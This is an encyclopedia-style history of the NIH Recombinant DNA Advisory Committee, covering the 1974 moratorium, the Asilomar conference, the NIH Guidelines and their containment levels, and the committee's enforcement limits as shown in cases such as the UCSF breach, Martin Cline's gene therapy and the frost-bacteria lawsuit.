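# The NIH Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee and public oversight of genetic engineering

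## Gene splicing, the 1974 moratorium and the founding of the committee

The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) advised the Director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of biomedical research, from 1974 to 2019. Recombinant DNA is DNA made by joining pieces from different sources, usually so that a living cell will copy the result. The committee drafted the first American safety rules for such work, which NIH issued in 1976 as the NIH Guidelines, and later reviewed trials of gene therapy in human patients. NIH created the committee because biologists who had become uneasy about their own experiments postponed some of them and asked for one.

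### How scientists make recombinant DNA

Laboratories at Stanford University and the University of California, San Francisco developed gene splicing between 1971 and 1973. Researchers cut DNA, join pieces from different sources, and insert the combined DNA into a cell, which copies it as it divides.

Researchers cut DNA with restriction enzymes, bacterial proteins that slice the molecule wherever a particular short sequence occurs. The most important one in this history was EcoRI, which came from Herbert Boyer's San Francisco laboratory in 1972. It cuts the two strands of the sequence GAATTC at slightly different places, so each piece ends in a short single-stranded tail.

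Those tails make DNA easy to join because any tail that EcoRI leaves can pair with any other, whether the DNA came from a virus, a frog or a bacterium. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, credits this finding to Janet Mertz, a Stanford graduate student, and Ronald Davis, a new assistant professor there. They showed that cut ends stick together on their own at low temperature, and that a second enzyme, DNA ligase, seals the join.

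A piece of foreign DNA needs a carrier to get into a cell and multiply. The usual carrier is a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that copies itself inside a bacterium independently of the chromosome. Researchers splice the foreign DNA into the plasmid and treat bacteria with a calcium solution that lets the plasmid in. Most researchers used *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*), the species geneticists knew best, which also lives in the human gut.

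The bacteria then copy the plasmid as they divide. Both daughter cells inherit it, so one cell grows into a colony that holds millions of identical copies, or clones, of the foreign piece. If the plasmid also carries a gene for resistance to an antibiotic, the researcher can add that drug to kill every cell that did not take up the plasmid. By October 1973 John Morrow, another Stanford student, had used this method with Boyer and the Stanford geneticist Stanley Cohen to grow frog DNA in *E. coli*. The bacteria also transcribed the frog DNA into RNA, the first stage in making a protein. That suggested bacteria might one day manufacture human insulin, but also that they might manufacture something harmful.

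### The tumour virus experiment

The alarm had started two years earlier, over a planned experiment that nobody finished. In December 1970 Mertz joined the laboratory of the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, whose group studied SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. She planned to splice SV40 genes into a plasmid and grow them in *E. coli*, where she could study them one at a time. In June 1971 she described the plan to a summer class at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, and her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object.

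Pollack reasoned that SV40 makes human cells in a dish look like tumour cells, and *E. coli* lives in people, so a bacterium with SV40 genes might escape the laboratory, settle in somebody's gut and spread. Unlike a spilled chemical, bacteria multiply. Neither man knew whether this would happen, and Berg at first saw no real danger. But after asking around, Berg found that he could not rule it out, and in the autumn of 1971 he postponed that part of the work. His colleague David Jackson joined SV40 DNA to a plasmid in a test tube that October, but no one in the laboratory put the product into a cell. When Mertz made such molecules by her quicker method in 1972, she destroyed them with steam.

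There was evidence against the fear. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, recounts a meeting of about 100 scientists in January 1973 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. They reviewed the known viruses and found no proof that any caused cancer in humans. Some early polio vaccine had contained live SV40, and the available figures on several million recipients showed no change in cancer rates. But these findings concerned the virus on its own, and could not settle what its genes would do inside a gut bacterium, since nobody had made one. Ordinary laboratory practice was also a cause for concern. Biologists still sucked cultures into glass tubes by mouth, and when Berg had his staff tested after the meeting, all of them had antibodies to SV40, though none was ill.

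Francis Black of Yale was among those present who saw drawbacks to caution. He argued that safety measures would use up grant money and slow the search for a cure, so even five or ten deaths might be acceptable in exchange for the lives saved. James Watson, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, answered that the dead might be people who had no part in the experiments and would get none of the fame.

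Until June 1973, the worry was about tumour viruses. It widened that month when Boyer told the Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids, an informal summer meeting of specialists, that he and Cohen had joined two plasmids carrying resistance to different antibiotics. Two younger researchers asked the chairs, Maxine Singer of NIH and Dieter Söll of Yale, to make time to discuss hazards. On the last morning, those still present voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences, the private body that advises the US government on science, and to publish the letter. The Academy then asked Berg for help.

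### The letter of July 1974

Berg convened six other scientists for a day at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in April 1974. *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974), published that July with eleven signatures, contained their conclusions and four requests.

- Scientists everywhere should voluntarily defer two kinds of experiment. One was building plasmids that would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxin genes they did not already have, or combinations of resistance not found in nature. The other was linking DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself, such as a plasmid.
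- Scientists should weigh carefully any plan to splice ordinary animal DNA into bacterial carriers, because many animal cells contain sequences that also occur in tumour viruses.
- The NIH Director should consider at once setting up an advisory committee to oversee research on the hazards, develop ways to limit the spread of the new molecules, and write guidelines.
- Scientists from around the world should meet early in 1975 to decide what to do next.

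The deferral was much narrower than the halt to all gene splicing that people often remember. Morrow's frog experiment, for example, fell under the request for careful thought rather than the deferral. The signers also admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", that they had few data, and that the deferral would hinder worthwhile experiments. The deferral was to last until somebody had evaluated the hazards or found ways to stop the molecules spreading.

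Nobody had the power to enforce the moratorium, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, scientists universally observed it, although many protested. It probably helped that the signers were restricting their own work. Cohen and Boyer, whose plasmid work was most directly affected, both signed, though not purely out of public spirit. Fredrickson reports that Cohen learned of the MIT meeting a day late, found that no plasmid expert had been there, and threatened to write his own letter before Berg asked him to join.

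### NIH sets up the committee

NIH's *About Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC)* dates the committee's founding to October 7, 1974, less than three months after the letter requesting it and more than four months before the conference that the letter also called for. The charter gave the new body, at first called the Recombinant DNA Molecule Program Advisory Committee, the same three tasks that Berg's group had proposed, in nearly the same words.

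Robert Stone was NIH Director when the committee was founded in October 1974, and DeWitt Stetten Jr., an NIH deputy director, was chairman at its first meeting. Some reference works wrongly give these roles to Donald Fredrickson. The Institute of Medicine's *Oversight of Gene Transfer Research* (2014) says he founded the committee in 1974 as NIH Director, and the National Library of Medicine describes him as its chairman. Fredrickson took office as Director on July 1, 1975, according to NIH's biographical page, *Donald S. Fredrickson, M.D.*, after a year as president of the Institute of Medicine. He did a great deal to shape the committee afterwards, which may explain the mistake, but he wrote in the preface to his memoir that he "unsuspectingly inherited" the job.

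The first members were all scientists or physicians. NIH founded the committee separately from the Asilomar conference, but eleven of the thirteen people on the first roster, counting Stetten and the executive secretary, also appear on the conference's list of participants.

### The Asilomar conference

The conference ran from February 24 to 27, 1975, at the same centre as the 1973 meeting. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, lists 155 participants: 83 from American research, government and industrial institutions, 51 from abroad, and 21 from the news media. Attendance was by invitation. The organisers wanted people who were doing or planning the experiments and experts who could help judge the hazards, and Berg decided the final list. A few lawyers also attended. The reporters agreed not to file stories until the meeting was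 over.

Many of the participants were experts in molecular biology, but few knew much about infectious disease. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics, asked the panel on plasmids how many of its members had handled organisms capable of causing one. They admitted, rather sheepishly, that they had too little experience. Anderson and a colleague presented evidence that K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was unlikely to pass its plasmids to other gut bacteria, but according to Fredrickson, the debate moved too fast for anyone to absorb such findings properly.

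Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted the moratorium lifted without the categorical restrictions that the plasmid panel proposed. Singer asked him what had changed in six months. Most of the panel on animal viruses thought that existing rules for moderately risky tumour viruses would be enough. Andrew Lewis, an NIH virologist, was the only dissenter, arguing that such work should wait for safer carriers.

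The proposal that let the participants move forward came largely from Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England. Until then people had mostly discussed physical containment, meaning laboratory practices, equipment and buildings that keep organisms from escaping. Brenner pressed for biological containment as well, which meant using bacteria and carriers weakened so that they would survive poorly if they escaped. Participants could then ask how many barriers an experiment needed instead of whether it was dangerous, which nobody knew. The virus panel changed its position within a day and backed both kinds of containment.

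On the last evening before the vote, a panel of lawyers described negligence suits, workers' compensation and the possibility that the Secretary of Labor might write the rules. Fredrickson thinks this frightened the scientists into uniting. The organisers stayed up drafting a statement, and the participants went through it section by section the next morning. They agreed overwhelmingly that most of the work should resume under safeguards, with containment designed into every experiment and matched to the estimated risk. They also agreed that some experiments should wait, including the cloning of toxin genes and of DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. Only four or five people voted against the statement as a whole, though this slightly overstates the consensus. Cohen objected that he could not support a text whose wording he had not seen, and Anderson voted yes because he had not had time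 to think it through.

### What the conference left out

At the opening of the conference, David Baltimore, a virologist at MIT, announced that two subjects would not be discussed: the genetic engineering of human beings and military uses of gene splicing. Yi reports that he excluded them because he thought ethical and political questions would obscure the technical discussion of hazards. The programme included a session on ethical and legal concerns, but the lawyers who filled it spoke about liability and the public's right to a say. The organisers considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who wanted to talk about eugenics and who controls the direction of research, but decided against it. Signer and other members of Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, sent the conference an open letter arguing that molecular biologists could not regulate this work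 wisely by themselves. The participants received copies but never formally discussed it.

Brandt (2025), in *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, traces public argument about cloning and redesigning human beings to the early 1960s, when prominent geneticists were themselves promoting such ideas. In her view, Asilomar narrowed that debate from values to laboratory risk.

The conference also left out commerce, for a less principled reason. In November 1974, four months after Cohen and Boyer signed the letter, Stanford applied for a patent on their methods. Berg knew about the application before the conference and worried that publicity would derail the discussion of safety. Robert Helling, a co-author of the first cloning paper who had refused to sign away his claim as an inventor, asked Cohen about it during the meeting, but Cohen would not discuss it. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar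 Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* said that the techniques had no practical application yet. That was true in early 1975, but Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in April 1976.

The narrow agenda had some justification. The participants had three and a half days and barely agreed on containment by lunchtime on the last day, so they probably could not have settled eugenics as well. Whether they were right to leave it out is still disputed. But the committee started with the same omissions, since its charter covered hazards, their spread and guidelines for investigators, but not human engineering, weapons or patents. On February 28, the day after the conference closed, the committee met for the first time and adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories.

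### The bodies involved

The RAC advised the NIH Director on recombinant DNA research and the rules for it, and the Director had the final word on whether to follow that advice. An institutional biosafety committee (IBC) reviews recombinant DNA work at its own university, hospital or company. An institutional review board (IRB) is the local committee that protects people who take part in research. Since 1966, NIH has required one for the clinical studies it funds. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has legal power over drug trials and products, including gene therapies, regardless of who pays for them.

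### Timeline

- **July 1974:** Berg and ten colleagues call for a partial moratorium, an NIH committee and an international conference.
- **October 1974:** NIH establishes the committee.
- **February 1975:** The Asilomar conference ends the moratorium, and the committee holds its first meeting.
- **1976:** NIH issues the NIH Guidelines.
- **1990:** Researchers treat a child with an inherited immune disorder in the first approved gene therapy study, as the Institute of Medicine records in *Historical and Policy Timelines for Recombinant DNA Technology* (2014).
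- **1997:** The FDA becomes the only body that approves gene therapy trials, and the RAC keeps an advisory role.
- **2019:** NIH gives the committee a wider remit and a new name, the Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee (NExTRAC).
- **2025–2026:** NExTRAC comes to an end, and a draft policy to replace the committee's rules follows in 2026.

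## What power an advisory committee had

The RAC advised the NIH Director and never had the legal power to permit or forbid an experiment. Its advice still mattered much more than one would expect from its legal status, because scientists who took NIH money had to follow the Director's rules.

### Advice, funding conditions, regulations and licences

In *Recombinant DNA and Genetic Experimentation*, Fredrickson admits that after two or three months as NIH Director he could not have explained the difference between federal guidelines and regulations. The dispute over the RAC's power involved four kinds of control.

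- Advice, such as the RAC's recommendations, binds nobody.
- A funding condition binds whoever accepts the money. An institution that breaks it can lose grants, but breaking it is not in itself a crime. The NIH Guidelines worked this way.
- A regulation is a rule that an agency issues under an Act of Congress. It binds everyone it covers, whoever pays for their work.
- A licence is permission that a person or laboratory must hold before starting. Cook-Deegan, in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, describes a British authority that controls embryo research in this way.

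At first the Guidelines covered only research that NIH supported. In 1978 NIH extended them to every recombinant DNA experiment at any institution that received NIH money for such work, including experiments funded by others. Companies without NIH money were not covered unless they volunteered. The Guidelines are still "a term and condition of award", according to a comparison that NIH (2026) published with a draft replacement. The replacement would keep that arrangement.

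NIH could withdraw money from a gene-splicing laboratory, but it could not fine or imprison anyone. Regulation can add legal duties and criminal penalties, as American rules on dangerous pathogens do. Morse (2015) explains in *Pathogen Security-Help or Hindrance?* that a 2002 law requires anyone who possesses, uses or transfers a listed pathogen or toxin to register with the government, which may inspect the premises. Under a 2001 law, a person who knowingly keeps a biological agent without a justified peaceful purpose can go to prison for up to ten years.

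### How one application went through

In September 1982 Steven Lindow and Nickolas Panopoulos of the University of California, Berkeley, asked NIH for permission to spray engineered bacteria on potatoes, tomatoes and beans. Certain bacteria that live on crops trigger frost. They had altered some of these bacteria so that they would not, and hoped the altered bacteria would displace the natural ones and lengthen the growing season.

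The 1976 Guidelines banned the release of any organism containing recombinant DNA. From 1978, however, the Director could make exceptions, after public notice and the RAC's advice, if the experiment posed no significant risk to health or the environment. He first approved field tests of engineered corn and then, in April 1983, a test of tomato and tobacco plants, but practical difficulties kept the researchers from carrying them out. Berkeley's would therefore be the first approved release to take place.

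*Foundation on Economic Trends, et al. v. Margaret M. Heckler* (1985), a ruling by the federal appeals court in Washington, records the full sequence of events. The scientists applied on September 17, 1982. Five days later NIH announced the application and the coming RAC meeting in the Federal Register, the government's daily bulletin, and invited comments, but received none. On October 25 the committee asked about the number of test sites, gaps in the information and possible effects on rainfall, then voted seven to five in favour, with two abstentions.

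The Director could have approved the test on that vote, but he postponed his decision and suggested further consideration. The applicants then reduced the number of sites from six to one and made other changes. The committee voted 19 to 0 for approval on April 11, 1983, and the Director agreed on June 1. Five dissenting votes had been enough to get a smaller experiment, even though the committee's first vote was for approval.

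After approving an experiment, NIH relied largely on the institution to supervise it. The local biosafety committee had to certify that adequate safety measures were in place, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Oversight and Review of Clinical Gene Transfer Protocols* (2014). Under the current Guidelines, institutions must report significant problems, violations, accidents and illnesses to NIH within thirty days, and some exposures immediately. NIH depended on these committees partly because it had few staff. In the 1970s its Office of Recombinant DNA Activities, which administered the rules, described itself as "desperately understaffed".

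### Why NIH chose guidelines

Some officials at the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW), NIH's parent department, wanted formal regulations. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, Fredrickson preferred guidelines mainly because scientists who were used to freedom in research would accept them more readily and NIH could revise them more easily as the field changed. He also saw no need for new regulatory machinery beyond the RAC, since scientists already knew and supported the system in which panels of NIH experts made central decisions.

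The NIH Director also had a practical advantage. Directors had long been able to issue guidelines to the investigators they funded without holding hearings or inviting public comment. *Policy and Governance Perspectives for Regulation of Genome Edited Crops* (Wolt and Wolf, 2018) explains that to issue a regulation, an agency must publish its proposal, accept written comments for at least thirty days, and respond to them before making the rule final.

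But the guidelines proved less flexible than Fredrickson had hoped. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on the RAC, writes in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that the 1976 version had no clear procedure for changing it, so proposals to revise the rules could look like attempts to violate them. By 1978 NIH had also promised notice and an opportunity for comment before it granted exceptions. This brought some of the delay that comes with regulation, but NIH still had no authority over companies.

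### The bills of 1977 and 1978

Fredrickson did not oppose legislation to close that gap. In November 1976 he began chairing a committee of federal agencies that considered how to extend the rules beyond NIH. Its members and their lawyers examined existing laws on workplace safety, toxic substances, the transport of hazardous materials and communicable disease. Fredrickson (1977), in *Summary Statement*, told a Senate subcommittee that no existing law or combination of laws clearly covered all uses of recombinant DNA. His committee wanted Congress to require registration of every project and a licence for every facility. It also wanted the law to cover production, because nobody could say exactly where research ended and production began.

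By March 1977 members of Congress had introduced two bills, and fourteen more followed over the next few years. Senator Edward Kennedy's bill would have created a federal commission to license research facilities, according to *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, a *Reason* article hostile to the plan. Such a commission would have taken power from NIH and its scientific advisers. The House proposals generally kept authority within HEW.

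After the bills stalled in 1977, House members Harley Staggers and Paul Rogers planned a simpler measure that would last two years. Zimmerman's *The Recombinant DNA Act*, a paper for a House subcommittee, sets out the measure's provisions.

- The containment and experimental sections of the NIH Guidelines would apply to everyone, including companies.
- The Secretary of HEW could inspect laboratories, suspend the department's grants, impose a civil penalty of $5,000 or ask a court to stop the work.
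- States and cities could keep stricter rules only if they were necessary to protect health or the environment.
- A national commission would study policy and the long-term uses of genetic manipulation, but would regulate nothing.

Fredrickson endorsed the plan as the most promising solution so far. It would have left the safety rules unchanged but given the government a way to enforce them against people who did not need federal funding.

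Congress passed none of the bills, although Zimmerman reports that nearly everyone agreed the NIH Guidelines should be the national standard. Members got stuck on amendments about minor procedures. University administrators lobbied for a federal law that would override local rules, and environmental groups lobbied against it. Some scientists feared that any federal involvement would mean repression, a fear Zimmerman attributes to their poor understanding of administrative law.

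Events outside Congress also made legislation seem less urgent. Cook-Deegan notes that the RAC had started work and added members from outside science, while scientists increasingly agreed that an accidental disaster was unlikely. The first successes in cloning mammalian genes drew attention to the benefits of the research. Harlyn Halvorson, a former president of the American Society for Microbiology, led a vigorous lobbying campaign against the bills.

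The Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, suggested in 1976 that HEW apply the rules to everyone under its existing power to control communicable disease. Fredrickson's committee doubted that this law clearly covered everything, but Zimmerman reports that a later administration review found the approach legally workable. Officials set it aside largely because they thought it might set a precedent for regulating other activities. Companies therefore stayed outside the rules partly because Congress could not agree and partly because the administration was unwilling to extend the use of an existing law.

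### Breaches in California and a mistaken case at Harvard

Congress did not learn until late 1977 that researchers at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) had cloned the rat insulin gene using the plasmid pBR322 before NIH allowed anyone to use it. Learning this earlier might have changed the legislative outcome. The RAC had provisionally approved the plasmid in January 1977 and asked for more data, but the Guidelines also required the Director to certify it. The laboratory heard about the committee's approval by telephone. Axel Ullrich, a German postdoctoral researcher who had been in the country for six months, apparently did not know that approval and certification were different, and began cloning. A colleague, Peter Seeburg, used the same plasmid to clone the rat growth hormone gene.

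Ullrich and others learned of the mistake at a meeting on February 4. They built no new clones but kept growing and examining the ones they had. In March the department's chairman, William Rutter, spoke by phone with DeWitt Stetten, the NIH deputy director who had chaired the RAC's first meeting, and Ullrich then destroyed the bacteria. He cloned the gene again with a certified plasmid, and the university announced the success in May.

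Neither Rutter nor Howard Goodman, who ran the laboratory where Ullrich worked, formally reported the breach to NIH or to the university's biosafety committee. The committee's chairman heard rumours through a technician. The director of the NIH office that administered the Guidelines apparently found out only in September, when a *Science* reporter called him. The Senate held hearings in November, but the university and NIH ended their investigations without further action.

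The breach was not dangerous. Tests completed that May found pBR322 to be among the safest plasmids available, and NIH certified it in July. NIH's failure to find out what had happened was more serious. Eighteen years later, in a patent case between the university and the drug company Eli Lilly, a federal judge found that the researchers had knowingly broken the rules after February 4, kept DNA from the forbidden experiments, and published data from it as if it came from the permitted plasmid. The university appealed, and some of the facts were still in dispute when Cook-Deegan wrote, but Lilly's lawyers had obtained documents and testimony that NIH had not obtained in its own investigation.

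NIH held up the recombinant DNA grants of Charles Thomas of Harvard Medical School for five months after the Environmental Defense Fund discovered that NIH had no formal agreement on file for his experiments. Thomas had served on the committee that drafted the Guidelines, and he openly called the dangers of recombinant DNA research imaginary. Investigators concluded that he had followed the safety rules throughout, and that Harvard, NIH and Thomas shared responsibility for the missing paperwork.

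Cook-Deegan's count of two known violations of the Guidelines in federally funded work, the one at UCSF and Martin Cline's experiments on patients (described below), is too low. AP's *Scientist responsible for faulty cloning suspended* reports that Samuel Ian Kennedy, a researcher at the University of California, San Diego, acknowledged accidentally cloning a virus in violation of federal guidelines. The university suspended him for only a day, while it secured his laboratory after someone stole a bottle of rabies vaccine virus.

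### Martin Cline's experiments abroad

The most serious violation involved patients. In May 1979, Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles, asked the university's IRB for permission to try gene therapy. The IRB and the biosafety committee at first each deferred to the other. Cline then proposed to cut up the DNA before use so that it would no longer count as recombinant and the Guidelines would not apply. This change probably made the treatment less likely to work and may have made it more dangerous. All four outside experts who reviewed his plan judged it premature.

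In July 1980 Cline went ahead abroad, treating a 21-year-old woman in Israel and a 16-year-old girl in Italy who both had thalassaemia, an inherited blood disease. He took cells from each patient, exposed them to DNA carrying a globin gene, which helps make the oxygen-carrying protein in blood, and put them back after irradiating part of her bone marrow. He had told both patients that he would not use recombinant DNA, but he did. UCLA's IRB rejected his application the day after he finished in Italy.

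Rumours reached NIH, which wrote to UCLA in September. The *Los Angeles Times* published the story in October. Fredrickson appointed a committee of NIH employees to investigate rather than asking the RAC to judge the case. The committee found in 1981 that Cline had broken both the Guidelines and the federal regulations that protect people in research. NIH ended several of his grants. For three years, he had to attach the committee's report to any application for NIH money, clinical research or recombinant DNA work. He had already resigned as head of his department.

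The Institute of Medicine says that NIH barred Cline from receiving funding. But Cook-Deegan, who used NIH's case files, says the penalty made grants much harder for Cline to get but did not rule them out. He considers the damage to Cline's reputation the main punishment, and a fitting one because Cline probably wanted fame.

The case shows the limits of a funding condition, since NIH could punish Cline only after he had treated the patients, and only because he wanted its grants. It is weaker evidence that formal regulation would have stopped him, because he also broke the rules protecting research subjects, which were already regulations.

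### The court case over the frost bacteria

In September 1983, three months after the Director approved the Berkeley field test, the Foundation on Economic Trends sued, along with two other environmental groups and two individuals, including the activist Jeremy Rifkin. They relied on the National Environmental Policy Act of 1970, which requires federal agencies to write a detailed environmental impact statement before any major action that would significantly affect the environment. An agency that is unsure whether it needs one usually prepares a shorter environmental assessment to find out.

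On May 18, 1984, about a week before the scientists planned to start, a district judge blocked the test and barred NIH from approving any other release of engineered organisms. The government and the university appealed.

In 1985 the D.C. Circuit upheld the order blocking the Berkeley test until NIH completed a proper assessment. NIH's 1976 impact statement had identified the spread of engineered organisms as a possible hazard, but the judges could find only one sentence discussing it, in the RAC's minutes. That sentence, taken almost word for word from the scientists' application, said that wind or insects might carry some bacteria away but few would survive. Nobody had considered what the survivors might do. The government argued that NIH had done the necessary review and had only failed to label it an environmental assessment, but the judges replied that the analysis itself was missing.

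The court lifted the ban on all other approvals. It decided that the law did not yet require NIH to write an impact statement for its 1978 change of policy or for releases as a whole. NIH could keep approving releases case by case if it assessed each experiment properly, though it had to at least consider a broader statement. The judges did not find that the bacteria were dangerous. The trade newsletter Pink Sheet reported that when the Foundation later tried to stop NIH from reviewing companies' proposals, the district judge refused because the appeals court had found no legal basis for blocking the reviews.

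The ruling also showed that a funding condition could have legal force. The university argued that the environmental law bound only federal agencies. The judges answered that the university had accepted NIH money knowing that it would need NIH's approval, and could not lawfully go ahead if that approval was invalid. The plaintiffs could therefore use a defect in NIH's review to stop a university's experiment.

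Judge George MacKinnon agreed with the result but was much more sympathetic to the RAC. He pointed out that the Foundation had ignored NIH's invitation to comment, and thought NIH would probably have dealt with the Foundation's objections if they had been raised in time. He also warned that such lawsuits could cripple a promising science. His complaint about timing was fair, but NIH did not need the Foundation to tell it about a hazard it had itself identified in 1976. A lack of expertise may have been the problem. In February 1984, a House subcommittee had warned that the RAC had neither the knowledge nor the jurisdiction to judge environmental hazards adequately.

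### Promoting and policing the same research

In a 1984 report that the D.C. Circuit quoted, the congressional Office of Technology Assessment saw a conflict between NIH's role as a "quasi-regulator" of genetic research through the Guidelines and its promotion of that research with large amounts of money. Critics could reasonably doubt that NIH would look hard for problems in research it wanted to succeed.

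The telephone call about the UCSF breach is the best evidence for this objection. Rutter later testified that he and Stetten had conducted it "to convey the fact, but not to create a need to disclose". They spoke in the same week that Fredrickson's committee sent its proposals for legislation to the Secretary of HEW. If Rutter's account is right, a senior NIH official knew about an embarrassing violation while Congress was deciding whether to trust NIH with the rules, and allowed it to go formally unreported. But the judge in the patent case did not believe some of Rutter's other testimony.

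Fredrickson answered that scientists already trusted decisions by NIH's expert panels, and that open meetings would protect the RAC from charges of secrecy. He accepted that the public had a right to more control over science, but told the Senate that this control should not go beyond what safety clearly required, because it might then hold back successful research.

Walters adds the practical defence that few scientists in the 1970s could risk ignoring the rules, because NIH and the National Science Foundation paid for most recombinant DNA research. He also says that Fredrickson supported the RAC while leaving it completely independent. The Cline case counts somewhat in NIH's favour, since the agency punished a prominent scientist it had funded.

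But the threat of losing federal money matters less when more of the money comes from elsewhere. Walters cites NIH figures showing that industry's spending on health research tripled from $6.2 billion in 1986 to $18.6 billion in 1995, while federal spending only doubled, to $13.4 billion. He thought the RAC had worked well at NIH, but he saw good arguments for having similar committees in the future report to a Cabinet secretary or an independent agency.

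## How safety rules were matched to risk and then loosened

The NIH Guidelines of June 1976 ranked experiments by how dangerous they might be, required stronger barriers for those that seemed riskier, and banned a few kinds of work. By July 1981 NIH had exempted most gene splicing in K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli*. Tests and expert meetings had persuaded most specialists that the strain was harmless. NIH had also heard repeatedly that European laboratories were going ahead with experiments that its rules delayed.

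### Four kinds of laboratory

Singer (1977) explained the new rules to other biologists in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*. The rules set four levels of physical containment, each adding precautions to the one below it.

- P1 was an ordinary laboratory with open benches, like the ones where hospitals grow bacteria from patients. Visitors could walk in. Staff could still suck liquids into glass tubes by mouth if they plugged the tubes with cotton, although NIH preferred mechanical devices.
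- P2 ruled out mouth pipetting, eating and smoking, and limited access while the work was going on. Researchers had to contain any procedure that threw up a lot of spray, such as blending, usually in a ventilated safety cabinet.
- P3 required a laboratory away from public areas, with air flowing in from the corridor so that germs would not drift out. Researchers wore gloves and did all open work inside cabinets.
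- P4 required a sealed building, or a sealed part of one, of the type that scientists use for the deadliest diseases. People changed all their clothes on the way in, including underwear, and showered each time they left. They handled the organisms through glove ports in airtight cabinets. The United States had only a few such facilities.

### Three grades of bacteria

Because microbes can escape from any laboratory, researchers also had to use bacteria that would survive poorly outside one. The Guidelines set three grades of biological containment for *E. coli*, called EK1, EK2 and EK3 after the K-12 strain. EK1 used ordinary K-12, with the inserted DNA carried by either a plasmid that could not transfer itself to other bacteria or a suitable bacterial virus.

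EK2 bacteria, or the carriers used to bring foreign DNA into them, had extra mutations. Some strains needed nutrients that a laboratory supplies but that are scarce in nature, and some were sensitive to sunlight or to bile in the gut. A system qualified as EK2 only if no more than one cell in 100 million could maintain the foreign DNA under natural conditions. *Summary of the Proposed Guidelines for Research on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, an NIH document containing the draft rules and comments from a February 1976 hearing, describes one way to test this. The researcher mixes the weakened bacteria with a strain that readily transfers plasmids and another that could receive them, leaving out the nutrients the weakened strain needs. The researcher then tracks a marker gene, such as one for antibiotic resistance, to see whether it survives in any of the three strains.

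A millilitre of dense culture holds roughly a billion bacteria, so even at a rate of one in 100 million, about ten cells might preserve the DNA after a small spill. The Guidelines therefore set both a physical and a biological containment level for every *E. coli* experiment, so that one barrier could make up for a failure in the other.

EK3 systems had to meet the EK2 standard and also pass tests in animals, including humans or other primates. By January 1977 nobody had submitted one. NIH had certified only three EK2 systems: the weakened strain χ1776 with either of two plasmids, and one modified bacterial virus. It had not yet certified pBR322, the plasmid used in the San Francisco breach.

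Commentators at the February hearing disagreed about how far to trust these barriers. Peter Barton Hutt, a lawyer, thought physical containment depended too much on fallible people, and that biological containment had to provide the protection whenever there was any potential risk. Robert Sinsheimer, a biologist at the California Institute of Technology, doubted that biological containment would be adequate either. He wanted researchers to replace *E. coli* with a microbe not associated with people or animals. Berg replied that *E. coli* was the most likely source of a safe system because scientists knew it so well, and that a new organism would leave the questions about risk unanswered. The Guidelines kept K-12 but urged scientists to develop alternatives.

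### The banned experiments

The Guidelines prohibited some experiments even in a P4 laboratory, because the consequences of a failure might be too serious.

- Researchers could not use DNA from the more dangerous pathogens, such as smallpox, Lassa and yellow fever viruses, or from tumour viruses that the National Cancer Institute rated a moderate risk.
- They could not deliberately clone genes for very potent poisons, such as botulinum toxin, diphtheria toxin and snake venom.
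- They could not use DNA from plant pathogens to make something likely to be more virulent or to attack more species.
- They could not release any organism containing recombinant DNA into the environment.
- They could not give microbes a resistance to drugs that the microbes do not acquire naturally, if this might make a drug less useful in medicine or farming.

A sixth rule limited the volume of cultures known to make harmful products.

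The list was narrower than the 1974 moratorium in its treatment of animal viruses. The moratorium had covered splicing any animal virus DNA into a plasmid, but the Guidelines allowed some of this work at the highest levels of containment. In principle, a laboratory with access to a P4 facility could now do something like the SV40 experiment that Mertz had abandoned.

### One experiment in 1976 and in 1981

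Suppose a researcher in 1977 wanted to cut up all the DNA from adult human tissue, clone the pieces in *E. coli* K-12 and search the colonies for a useful gene. Biologists called this a "shotgun" experiment.

The researcher would first check the list of bans, which did not cover the experiment. The researcher would then check whether the DNA was a single purified piece or a mixture, which required more containment because it might include unknown and harmful genes. The last check was where the DNA came from. Among shotgun experiments, those using human DNA were in the strictest class, because human genes might function in a human body and primate tissue might harbour viruses that infect people.

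| Source of the foreign DNA | Containment under the 1976 Guidelines |
|---|---|
| Adult tissue of humans or other primates | P4 and EK2, or P3 and EK3 |
| Embryonic tissue of primates | P3 and EK2 |
| Other mammals, and birds | P3 and EK2 |
| Frogs, fish and other cold-blooded vertebrates | P2 and EK2 |
| Plants that make no toxins and carry no disease | P2 and EK1 |
| Harmless bacteria that swap genes with *E. coli* in nature | P1 and EK1 |
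| Animal viruses | P4 and EK2, or P3 and EK3 |

No EK3 system existed, so the researcher needed χ1776 or another certified EK2 system and a place in one of the country's few P4 laboratories. The requirement fell by one step, either physical or biological, if the researcher purified the desired piece of DNA to 99% before splicing it and had evidence that it contained no harmful genes. After thoroughly characterising a clone and showing that it was free of harmful genes, the researcher could move it to a P2 laboratory and use ordinary K-12.

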